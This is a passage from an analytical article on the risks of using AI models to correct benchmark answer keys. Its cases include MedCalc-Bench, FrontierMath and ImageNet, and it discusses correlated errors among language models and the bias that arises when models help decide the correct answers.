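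A vote like this is good at removing occasional slips. If each run independently has a 10% chance of making a particular slip, at least four of five runs will make it less than once in 2,000 items. But if the model has misunderstood a scoring rule and applies it wrongly 95% of the time, at least four of the five runs will agree on the wrong answer about 98% of the time, so the vote makes this error slightly more likely to reach the key than a single run would. Repeated runs can only reveal where the model is inconsistent, so to expose a misunderstood rule, the maintainer needs a person, or a different model that doesn't share the misunderstanding.

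Deferring items also changes the test. The 160 deferred items are probably harder or less clear than average, since one model gave inconsistent answers to them. A maintainer who scores models only on the other 887 leaves out many of the items most likely to separate a good model from a better one.

### How far the old and new labels differ

Ye and colleagues measured the discrepancy between the old label and the new one as

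|old − new| / max(|old|, |new|)

and counted the item as a likely error if the result was above 0.05. This follows the 5% tolerance that the benchmark uses for grading equations. Labels of 10 and 10.4 differ by 3.8% and pass. Labels of 3 and 4 differ by 25% and don't. For whole-number scores below 20, even a difference of one point exceeds the threshold. If either label was "unknown", the two had to match exactly, and dates had thresholds of their own.

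| Result of the recomputation | Test items |
|---|---|
| New answer within the tolerance of the old one | 601 |
| New answer outside the tolerance | 220 |
| New answer is "unknown" | 66 |
| Deferred, no new answer | 160 |

The 220 and the 66 add up to 286 likely errors, or 27.3% of the test set. This is close to the audit's 26.6%, and Ye and colleagues take the match as a sign that the result doesn't depend on a particular prompt or workflow. But only the totals match, and the two lists could contain different items. Models also produced both lists, so a shared misconception could have inflated both.

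### What the physicians found

Three physicians on the team checked a sample. They first chose the calculators that fitted their specialties. A colleague ranked the items by discrepancy size, treating every "unknown" as the largest possible discrepancy, and sampled 50 from the ranked list. One physician recomputed each of the 50 from the note and the question without seeing either label. The physicians could consult references such as MDCalc and could answer that the score was not computable.

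The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 of the 50 items (74%), and the old labels matched on 10 (20%). Where both the label and the physician's answer were numbers, the team also calculated the difference between them as a percentage of their average. The mean difference was 72.7% for the old labels and 20.1% for the new ones.

The new key is clearly better on these 50 items, but 13 of its labels still failed, and all 13 had passed the vote. The new label was right on 37 items and the old label on 10, so both were wrong on at least three. If the two labels were never both right, the relabelling corrected 37 answers, replaced 10 right answers with wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another on three items. A maintainer who let Gemini overwrite the key without review would have accepted all 13 bad labels.

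The sample can't show how accurate the whole key is, because the team chose items with large disagreements. The old label is most likely to be badly wrong on these items, so the old key's 20% is far below its accuracy on the full test. The items may also be unusually hard for Gemini. No physician checked the 601 items on which the two labels agreed.

The study also defined agreement more loosely than the benchmark grades answers. For whole-number scores below 20, it counted a label as agreeing if it was within one point of the physician's answer, but the benchmark requires an exact match for rule-based scores. A new label of 4 would count as agreeing with a physician's 3, and the benchmark would mark a model wrong for answering 3. Some of the 37 labels may therefore still be too inaccurate to grade with.

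Much of the old key's poor result comes from its labels always being numbers or dates, never abstentions. The physician's answer and the old label were both numbers on only 34 of the 50 items, so the physicians must have declined to give a number on most or all of the other 16, where the old key could not match them. With the new key, both were numbers on 33 items, so Gemini seems to have abstained only once where a physician gave a number. This is some evidence that it wasn't answering "unknown" too readily.

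The study used one physician per item, so it can't show how often two would have agreed. They might well have differed on some items, because many notes follow a patient over weeks or months and the question rarely says whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. Some of the 13 failures may be defensible answers for a different day, and some of the 37 agreements may depend on the physician and Gemini having picked the same day. The physicians and Gemini could also consult the same website, so an error there could have misled both.

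Ye and colleagues extended the comparison to the full test set by assuming that the 50 items were typical of the 286 likely errors and that the old label was exactly right on the other 761. This gives an average error of 19.8% for the old key and at most 9.2% for the new one. But the 761 include the 160 deferred items, which have no new label, so we can't assume that old and new are close on them. Limiting the calculation to the 887 relabelled items gives about 23% for the old key and at most 10% for the new one. The new key still has the lower error, but this result also depends on the 50 being typical, which is doubtful given how the team chose them.

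The physicians' work also improved labels outside the sample. The team used the physicians' answers in the final key for the 50 items, then read Gemini's reasoning where it had disagreed with them. If the reasoning showed a systematic mistake, such as a misapplied criterion, the team corrected the same mistake in items that no physician had seen. A single adjudication can therefore fix several labels and catch consistent errors that a vote among copies of the model misses.

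### Scores on the old and new keys

If the new labels are right, the old key limits how high a good model can score. A model that gave the new answer to all 887 relabelled items would match the old key on only about 601 of them, or 68%. This makes it harder to show with the old key that one strong model is better than another.

The new labels may make models look better than they are. Scores on them can't include the 160 deferred items, which are probably harder than the rest. Gemini models also have an advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels and another Gemini model is likely to choose the same formula version and the same day in the patient's history. Scores for models from other developers are better evidence, though those models may make some of the same choices.

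Ye and colleagues ran two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the original benchmark and on v1.2, a revision that the benchmark's creators released in November 2025. Haiku's score rose from 50.7% to 65.3% and Sonnet's from 62.6% to 80.5%. Corrected labels may explain part of these gains, but v1.2 also replaced roughly 70% of the test items and annotations, and the new items may be easier.

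In January 2026, Anthropic published scores of 47.9% for Haiku and 54.4% for Sonnet without naming the version of the benchmark. Ye and colleagues infer that it used the original, since their own results on v1.2 were much further from these scores than their results on the original. For Sonnet, the v1.2 result differs from Anthropic's published score by 26 points.

### A new value, "cannot be answered", or deletion

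A maintainer can change a wrong answer, delete the item, or record that the question has no answer. Ye and colleagues stored new values for 220 items and "unknown" for 66, and also used the labels to train a small model. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) removed about 10% of the same benchmark's test items after a review by clinicians, before evaluating models on it. It left the other labels unchanged.

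| Replacement | Coverage | Difficulty | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | Keeps the item and its calculator | Rewards answers that the old key marked wrong | The new value is wrong, or right only under one version of the rule |
| "Cannot be answered" | Keeps the note and adds a test of abstention | Harder for models that always give a number | The maintainer treats a difficult question as an impossible one |
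| Deletion | Loses the item, and sometimes most of a calculator | Usually easier, because doubtful items are often hard ones | The test no longer covers the cases where models need checking |

Replacing the label with a new value changes the test least, because the mix of calculators stays the same. Scores rise if the old label was wrong and models were already giving the right answer. But a single value suits only questions with one right answer. The methadone patient's question has two, 960 under the older rule and 376 under the current one, and storing either would mark down a model that correctly applied the other rule.

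Labeling a faulty item "unknown" makes it a useful test of whether a model refuses when it should. A system that computes a sodium correction for a patient with low blood sugar is unsafe in a clinic, and an answer key can reward refusal only if it includes "unknown". The instructions must also change to include refusal as an option. A model that always gives a number would lose 7.4 points on the 887 items however well it calculates, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

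Deciding that a question has no answer also requires judgement about what a note leaves out. Some rule-based calculators need up to 31 pieces of information, and few notes include them all. If a note doesn't mention a past stroke, a doctor will usually assume there wasn't one, but no doctor would assume an albumin level. A strict cleaning model could mark many ordinary questions as unanswerable, and a lenient one would keep inventing values.

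Deletion avoids these decisions, but deleting all 286 likely errors and the 160 deferred items would leave only 601 of the 1,047. The losses would also be uneven. The audit's 279 flags fell on 40 calculators, an average of seven each, and most calculators have only about 20 items. If a bug affects every patient, deleting the items affected could remove a calculator altogether. The remaining items would be those on which the 2024 pipeline and Gemini agree, and these are likely to be easy for other models too. *From Scores to Steps* deleted fewer items and kept 940, but it must have left in more than half of the labels that Ye and colleagues consider likely errors.

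Some faults need a change to the question. More items would have a single right answer if the question named the guideline and the day of the patient's stay. Krohn-Grimberghe also added the calculator's full formula or scoring rules to the prompt, which raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, from 51.9% to 81.5%. He concludes that the benchmark mainly tests precise arithmetic and memory for formulas. Part of the gain may have another cause, because the added rules also show which version the answer key uses. The rewritten item no longer tests whether the model remembers the formula, but Krohn-Grimberghe considers this no loss because doctors look the formula up too.

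## What corrected answers do to scores, and the bias from checking only disputed ones

Correcting an answer key usually raises scores, as it seems to have done for the two Claude models on MedCalc-Bench. Scores rise if the old key counted right answers as wrong. But the cleaning model and others like it also score higher if the new key includes some of the cleaning model's own mistakes, so a higher score doesn't show that the key has improved.

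### FrontierMath before and after

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. The first version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level ones in Tier 4. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one, and almost no model will match a wrong stored answer by luck.

Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. When the benchmark launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged about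 a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

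The 147 corrected or removed problems are 42% of the original set, about eight times the share in which the second reviewers found errors in 2024. Those reviewers, who were experts, read a random sample, so they probably missed most of the errors in it.

Epoch AI had fixed one such error earlier, in January 2026, when it corrected the statement of one of its public sample problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the answer key was for the problem the author had meant to write.

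Errors like this also affected forecasts. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI guessed that further attempts by the same models would level off below 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. But the later review corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers. If the stored answer was wrong in all 128, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on version 1. Many of the problems that looked too hard may have been faulty.

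Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on version 2 are higher across the board and that the rankings are similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored a record 50% and 38% on version 1, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because these are different models, the comparison mixes the effect of the new answer key with real progress.

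Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, compares the same model's scores on the two versions of the benchmark, taking some scores from secondary leaderboards. GPT-5.5 went from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The article attributes most of this rise to the corrected problems, but the corrections can barely account for it. Version 1 had 48 private Tier 4 problems, so 35.4% is 17 right answers. Version 2 has 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems and all twelve corrected ones in version 1, then solved all twelve in version 2, it would have 29 right answers out of 41, or 71%. The reported score is at least as high as this best case, so some of the rise probably comes from different test settings or luck in a particular run.

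The claim about rankings also has a limited basis. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a post in which Epoch AI said it had added version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models". Choosing which models to rerun can favour some of them. When Epoch AI corrected the statement of a Tier 4 problem in January, it gave the new problem only to models that had scored above 10% on that tier, so weaker models had no chance to gain the point. One problem in 48 changes a score by only about two percentage points, but the same policy would matter more after a large revision.

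Neither the newsletter nor the list of changes names the reviewing model. abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, writes that GPT-5.5 "reportedly" helped find many of the errors, but gives no source. It is also unclear whether anyone checked the problems that weren't flagged. The final count was 147, while the list in May had about 117 problems (a third of 350), so the review went beyond that list. Either the AI review continued and flagged more problems, or people found errors that it had missed. As of mid-November, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections, which is reassuring only if someone has been looking for errors in the key that the reviewing model shares.

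### The same problem in medical testing

Evaluators of medical tests have long dealt with imperfect ground truth. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a new test detects an infection. It compares the results with those of an established test, which also makes mistakes. In a method called discrepant analysis, the laboratory then runs a third test on the patients for whom the first two disagree and treats its result as the truth. Where the first two agree, it accepts their result without another check.

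The procedure can only improve the new test's score. Every disagreement initially counts as an error by the new test, and the third test can remove it from the count, but nothing can turn an agreement into an error. If the new test and the established one both miss an infection, the patient is still recorded as healthy and both results count as correct.

*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared software's readings of bacterial culture images with those of laboratory technologists, and its review process was similar to cleaning an answer key. When the two disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director looked at the image again and sometimes found that the technologist had missed a colony. This review could not have found a colony that both the software and the technologist had missed.

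A related error, incorporation bias, arises when the test being evaluated is also used to help determine the correct answer. A systematic review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, recorded how each study of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests determined which patients were infected. One 2014 study compared four tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two were positive, so a test's own positive result could be one of the two needed to confirm it.

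When a model is used to clean an answer key, its disagreements with the key determine which items people review, and its answers may then replace the stored ones. If the maintainers change or remove only the items it disputed, its score can't fall, because every item on which it matched the key stays the same. Another model can lose points, since it may have matched an old answer that the maintainers replaced.

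Medical researchers can investigate disagreements between tests without changing the reported results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports further tests on the samples where the new test and the comparison method disagreed, but its performance figures are still based on the original comparison. A benchmark maintainer can similarly publish each model's scores on both the old and new answer keys.

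### A worked example

A made-up benchmark shows how large the bias can be. It has 1,000 questions with four options each, and 60 of the stored answers are wrong. The cleaning model answers 90% of the questions correctly, whether or not the stored answer is right, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reviewers read only the questions where the model disagrees with the stored answer. They correct every wrong stored answer they see, but when the stored answer is right, they replace it with the model's answer 30% of the time.

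| Old key | Cleaning model's answer | Items | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 846 | No review, key stays right |
| Right | Wrong | 94 | About 66 keys stay right, about 28 become wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 54 | Key becomes right |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different from the key | 4 | Key becomes right |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way as the key | 2 | No review, key stays wrong |

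The new key has about 30 errors, half as many as the old one. On this key, the cleaning model gets credit for 846 correct answers that already matched the old key, 54 correct answers that fixed errors in it, about 28 wrong answers that replaced correct ones, and two wrong answers that the old key shared. That adds up to about 930, or 93%, although only 90% of the model's answers are correct.

An unrelated model that is also 90% accurate but makes its mistakes independently matches 90% of the 970 right keys, which is 873 items, and about one of the 30 wrong ones. It scores 87.4%. A third model, related to the cleaning model, has the same accuracy but repeats 60% of the cleaning model's mistakes. It answers the other 40% of those items correctly and makes 40 mistakes on items the cleaning model got right, so it scores 90.6%.

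The same calculation gives scores for other kinds of review:

| | Old key | Reviewers accept 30% of wrong disputes | Perfect reviewers | No reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning model | 84.8% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Relative | 84.8% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Unrelated model | 84.8% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 81.3% |
| Wrong keys | 60 | 30 | 2 | 100 |

The old key put all three scores about five points too low, but it correctly showed that the models were equally good. The new key has fewer errors but ranks the models less accurately. The old errors were unrelated to any of the three models, so they lowered each score by the same amount. Nearly all of the new key's errors copy one model's mistakes, so that model gets credit for them. A maintainer who counts only the remaining errors would call the cleaning a success. The new key does measure the models' average level better, but it is a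 poor guide to which model is best.

All three scores rise when the reviewers accept 30% of the wrong disputes, so looking for a model that lost points would not reveal the problem. The wrong replacements help the relative only because it shares more than half of the cleaning model's mistakes. Each time the reviewers wrongly replace a good key, it has a 60% chance of gaining a point and a 40% chance of losing one. A model that shared less than half of the mistakes would lose points from these replacements on average.

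Missed errors cause little of this bias, because the cleaning model disputes 58 of the 60 wrong keys. That is a recall of 97%, better than most real methods achieve. Most of the bias comes from the reviewers' mistakes, which can only favour the cleaning model. Reviewers never see the items that only the unrelated model got wrong, so they can't replace a correct key with one of that model's mistakes.

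Better reviewing therefore narrows the gap between the cleaning model and the unrelated one, by about 1.8 points for every ten percentage points off the reviewers' error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the gap is about 2.1 points instead of 5.6. With perfect reviewers, it is 0.4. Without reviewers, the cleaning model's answers become the key, so that model scores 100%, and the key has more errors than before.

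The 30% is an assumption, and the true figure will vary by subject. A lost minus sign in a mathematics problem is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so FrontierMath's reviewers probably accepted far fewer wrong disputes than this. Reviewers are more likely to accept a plausible mistake where several answers seem defensible, as in much of medicine or law. Hiding the cleaning model's answer from reviewers helps, because they can then agree with its mistake only by making it themselves. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench did not see the model's answers.

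Perfect reviewers remove nearly all of the bias here because the cleaning model and the key almost never make the same mistake. That assumption may be too optimistic, because people and models can share a popular misconception. Suppose the cleaning model agrees with 20 of the 60 wrong keys, not two, and is still right on 90% of the questions overall. The reviewers check only disputed items, so they never see those 20. Even if they make no mistakes, the cleaning model scores 92.0% and an unrelated model with independent errors scores 88.3%. Closing this gap requires checking items on which the model and the key agree.

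### Bias or fair correction in word-sense labels

In the worked example, the cleaning model and the model related to it gain more from the new key than the unrelated model does. In real results, uneven gains like these can come from circularity or from a fair correction, and a study of word meanings shows how hard it can be to tell which.

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the meaning of a word in its context, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or a financial institution. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) revised a test set that other researchers had re-annotated by hand in 2022. A panel of language models flagged suspicious items. Three lexicographers then reviewed those items independently, and a rule fixed in advance settled each item on which at least two agreed. The revision changed 211 labels and removed 56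 items as unanswerable.

The team also trained a small word-sense system, Glite LENS, on labels from language models. It scored 87.4 on the 2022 version of the test and 90.5 on the revised one. Philippov and colleagues treat the second score only as confirmation, because the same language model was used for both the training labels and the revision. Given the bias in the worked example, we would expect a system related to the cleaning models to gain from the revision, and Glite LENS gained about three points.

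Corrections can also help a strong model far more than a weaker one even when every correction is right. When a maintainer replaces a wrong label, a model gains a point if it gives the new answer and loses one if it gives the old answer. Suppose that on 100 such items a strong model gives the new answer 80 times and the old one 10 times, while a weaker system gives the new answer 45 times and the old one 40 times. The strong model gains 70 points and the weaker system gains five. Older word-sense systems, which are small specialised models trained on hand-labelled text, may be especially likely to repeat the old labels if that text contains similar mistakes.

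Philippov and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They had leading language models relabel SemCor, the standard training text for the older systems, and retrained three of those systems without changing their design. The systems gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. If the language models had only replaced human judgements with their own habits, performance on labels from other people should have fallen or stayed the same. The gain is good evidence that the models' judgements about word senses are often better than the old labels, at least in SemCor, but it does not show that the 211 changes to the test set are all correct.

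A smaller bias could remain. On the hard items, agreement among the three lexicographers was only 0.54 on the scale where 1 is perfect, so some of their decisions could easily have gone the other way. Requiring two of three to agree reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer accepts a wrong dispute 10% of the time, a majority will accept it only about 3% of the time. But if each accepts it 30% of the time, the majority will still be wrong 22% of the time. If a dictionary divides a word's meanings too finely, the lexicographers may also all choose the same wrong sense.

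The leading language models score close to 95% on the revised test, and Philippov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best three model families. A few dozen labels biased towards one family could therefore put it ahead.

The lexicographers reviewed only the items the panel had selected. Philippov and colleagues note that a 2020 revision of TACRED, a benchmark for extracting relationships from text, also selected items by model disagreement but added a control sample. If annotators find as many errors in the control sample as in the selected items, the selection has not worked. If they find almost none, the unreviewed labels are probably sound.

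### Adding right answers without removing wrong ones

ImageNet allows a more direct test because people have rechecked all 50,000 of its validation images, including those that no model disputed. For ReImageNet, a relabelling published in 2026, annotators drew a box around each object they noticed and named it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted an original label as wrong if it matched none of the boxed objects. By this measure, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues had reviewed only the flagged images and confirmed errors in about 6% of the full set. The two studies define an error differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but checking only flagged images probably missed many of the errors.

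Guo wanted to know what happens when the builders of a benchmark deliberately keep the items that models fail. This is a common way to make a test harder, and Humanity's Last Exam is one of the benchmarks built in this way. The trouble is that models also fail an item when its label is wrong. Guo writes the relationship as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that the models fail, f is the share of all items that they fail, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the items the builders keep. The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever models fail wrongly labelled items more often than items in general.

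When Guo kept only the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group had failed, 1,892 remained, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. This selection kept about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the remaining images were suitable for a hard test, meaning that they were correctly labelled and showed a single object that none of the classifiers could name.

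ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark built this way. Its makers kept images that the image model CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could compare their labels with ReImageNet's. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear annotation, none of the accepted answers was correct.

Guo then corrected the scores in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts both the old labels and ReImageNet's. On the 5,464 images, it raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, a gain of 8.0 points. Strict scoring accepts only the objects that the annotators found, so it works only for the 4,767 images that contain something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On those, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of 1.0 point with an uncertainty range of −0.2 to 2.2, so the true gain could be zero.

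The different sets of images do not explain the contrast. Lenient scoring cannot add an answer to an image that contains none of the 1,000 classes, so its whole gain comes from the 4,767 images that strict scoring also covers. On those images alone, the lenient gain would be about 9.2 points, which makes the contrast larger.

This is because strict scoring also takes points away. It gave the best model credit for 26% of its former errors, adding about 9.3 points, but removed credit for 13% of its former successes, subtracting about 8.4. In those former successes, the model had named the same absent object as the old label. Lenient scoring has the same flaw as discrepant analysis, because it can turn a miss into a success but not the reverse.

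The remaining 697 images give an idea of how often a model can repeat a wrong label. The annotators found none of ImageNet's classes in them, so every accepted answer should be wrong. The best model's scores on the two sets imply that it gave an accepted answer on about half of the 697. It may have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, although the annotators could also have overlooked an object in some of the images. Either way, a maintainer who reviewed only the images where this model's answer differed from the key would have left about 350 of these labels unchecked.

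The rankings moved less than the scores under lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. This fits Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath. A stable ranking is only weak evidence that a cleaning model introduced no bias, because a bias in favour of a model already in first place would not change the order.

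A small change in scores can also mislead. Guo also examined ImageNet-A, another collection of images that models had misclassified, which nobody had fully relabelled. Two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged a sample of 600 labels, and both rejected the same 4%, which were counted as wrong. A person who labelled 200 images without seeing any model's output could decide on 140 of them and found 14 wrong labels, only one of which the two judges had caught. Correcting the labels with the judges' decisions hardly changed the scores, so without the human labels, a reader might have concluded that the answer key needed little correction.

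## Mistakes the cleaning model shares with the models it judges

When two strong models judged the ImageNet-A sample, they rejected the same labels and missed nearly all the wrong labels that a person found. Mistakes like these are correlated errors, which two models make on the same items more often than chance would predict. The cleaning model won't flag a wrong answer in the key if it makes the same mistake itself. It can also share a mistake with the evaluated models, whose scores then rise if a reviewer accepts the mistake as a correction.

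One MMLU question concerns a state law that makes first-time candidates collect five times as many signatures as people who have run before. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* reports results for 71 models, none of which chose the keyed option, D. If all 71 had guessed at random, about 18 would have chosen it. The page displays answers from six of the models, and five of those, from four developers, chose B. Either the key is wrong or the models share a misunderstanding of American election law, and asking more models would not settle which.

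### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of shared mistakes is how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On MMLU, where questions have four options, pairs of the 71 models matched on 60% of their joint errors on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs of 349 models matched on 42% on average, compared with 13% for random picks.

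The random baseline assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. But exam writers often include a wrong option that looks right, and two unrelated models can both choose it. Some of the agreement above the baseline therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Cleaning misses the shared error in either case, but when the question is the cause, switching to a cleaning model from another family may not help, because it may choose the same wrong option.

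Some pairs of models are nearly copies of each other. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A maintainer who polled both would learn little more than from polling one.

Another measure gives each model a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then correlates the two lists. The result, r, is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they fail exactly the same items, but it ignores which wrong option they chose. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a score that keeps this information and also allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good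 models look alike. Their score is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the observed agreement is no higher than the expected agreement.

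### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Both studies found that they do. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On MMLU, the figure was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company and a base architecture added 14 points, compared with five for the same increase in accuracy.

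Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of hard questions, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that variants of one developer's model could not produce the result. The trend appeared on both sets and within individual subjects, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. They present the trend as a correlation, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

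Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend. Suppose that 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and that two models err independently and at random. If each model answers 60% of the questions correctly, they will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the one-third baseline. If each answers 90% correctly, that share rises to 76%. Good models make few real mistakes together, so most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones that both answered correctly but whose key is wrong. Wrong keys also inflate Goel's score, which rises from 0.03 to 0.24 in this example.

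This probably affects the MMLU results, since about 6.5% of the benchmark's items are faulty. Where the old key is wrong, a study using it would count correct answers from Yue and Vance's models as shared mistakes. Repeating the analysis on expert-checked items would show how much of the trend remains.

Shared mistakes also distort scores when a model supplies the answer key. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the ground truth for all the others. This raised the scores of weaker models, which got credit for mistakes they shared with the judge. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost points for correct answers that the judge missed. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled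 its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

### Tests on newer models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 joint errors and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong, chance would produce matches on 27–38% of joint errors, though the Opus result could still be due to chance.

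The models were also consistent in these mistakes. On the questions that both missed, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 84–93% of repeated runs on average, and the Claude models gave theirs in 70–87%. A vote among copies of one model, like the vote that produced the new MedCalc-Bench labels, would accept many of these wrong answers. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, but the key may be wrong for at least one of them, since every model answered D and the key lists B.

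Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions reviewed by legal specialists. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may not be comparable with the 60% on MMLU. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% on any question that only one model fails.

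A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, ten points better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. Shared errors are only part of the reason the vote did worse than Gemini, because it also gives the weakest models equal weight. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a group of 15 random guessers would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore poor evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" answers that a vote can't recover.

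Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of model would make different mistakes when marking work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. They compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a system that returns only a probability for each permitted mark. They took the 84 wrong marks that Jev had given with the most confidence and compared them with the language models' marks for the same work. The marks matched in 96% of cases. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each language model gave that mark to other work with the same criterion and human score. For a second system of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, the marks matched in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

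The human marks are less certain here than the answer to a physics problem. Where several people had marked the work, they disagreed about 62 of the 72 items on which Jev was confidently wrong. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the models sharing a defensible reading that differs from the average marker's.

### Why models fail together

Shared training is the most common explanation for shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) lists as possible causes the text models learn from, the later training that shapes their behaviour, and the templates developers use to evaluate them. In the paper's test of one form of later training, the correlation between three small models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, after they were tuned to predict people's preferences. That form of training therefore doesn't seem to make errors more alike by itself,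 though the experiment was much smaller than a commercial training run.

Some questions would mislead almost any model. Among the hardest Colombian questions, two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a concrete option that sounded plausible.

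Models may also lack a convention that human markers know. In a set of learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human markers gave one of the top two marks 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most 4% of the time. The study doesn't show whether this is because the criteria in the prompt omitted something the markers had learned or because the models are all biased against high marks.

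Models sometimes make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to what they know. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of MMLU questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After general ability was accounted for, the strongest pattern was tied to the letter of the correct option, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then moved the options to different letters and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. When several models fail the same questions, that is therefore weak evidence that they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

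### When the official text was wrong

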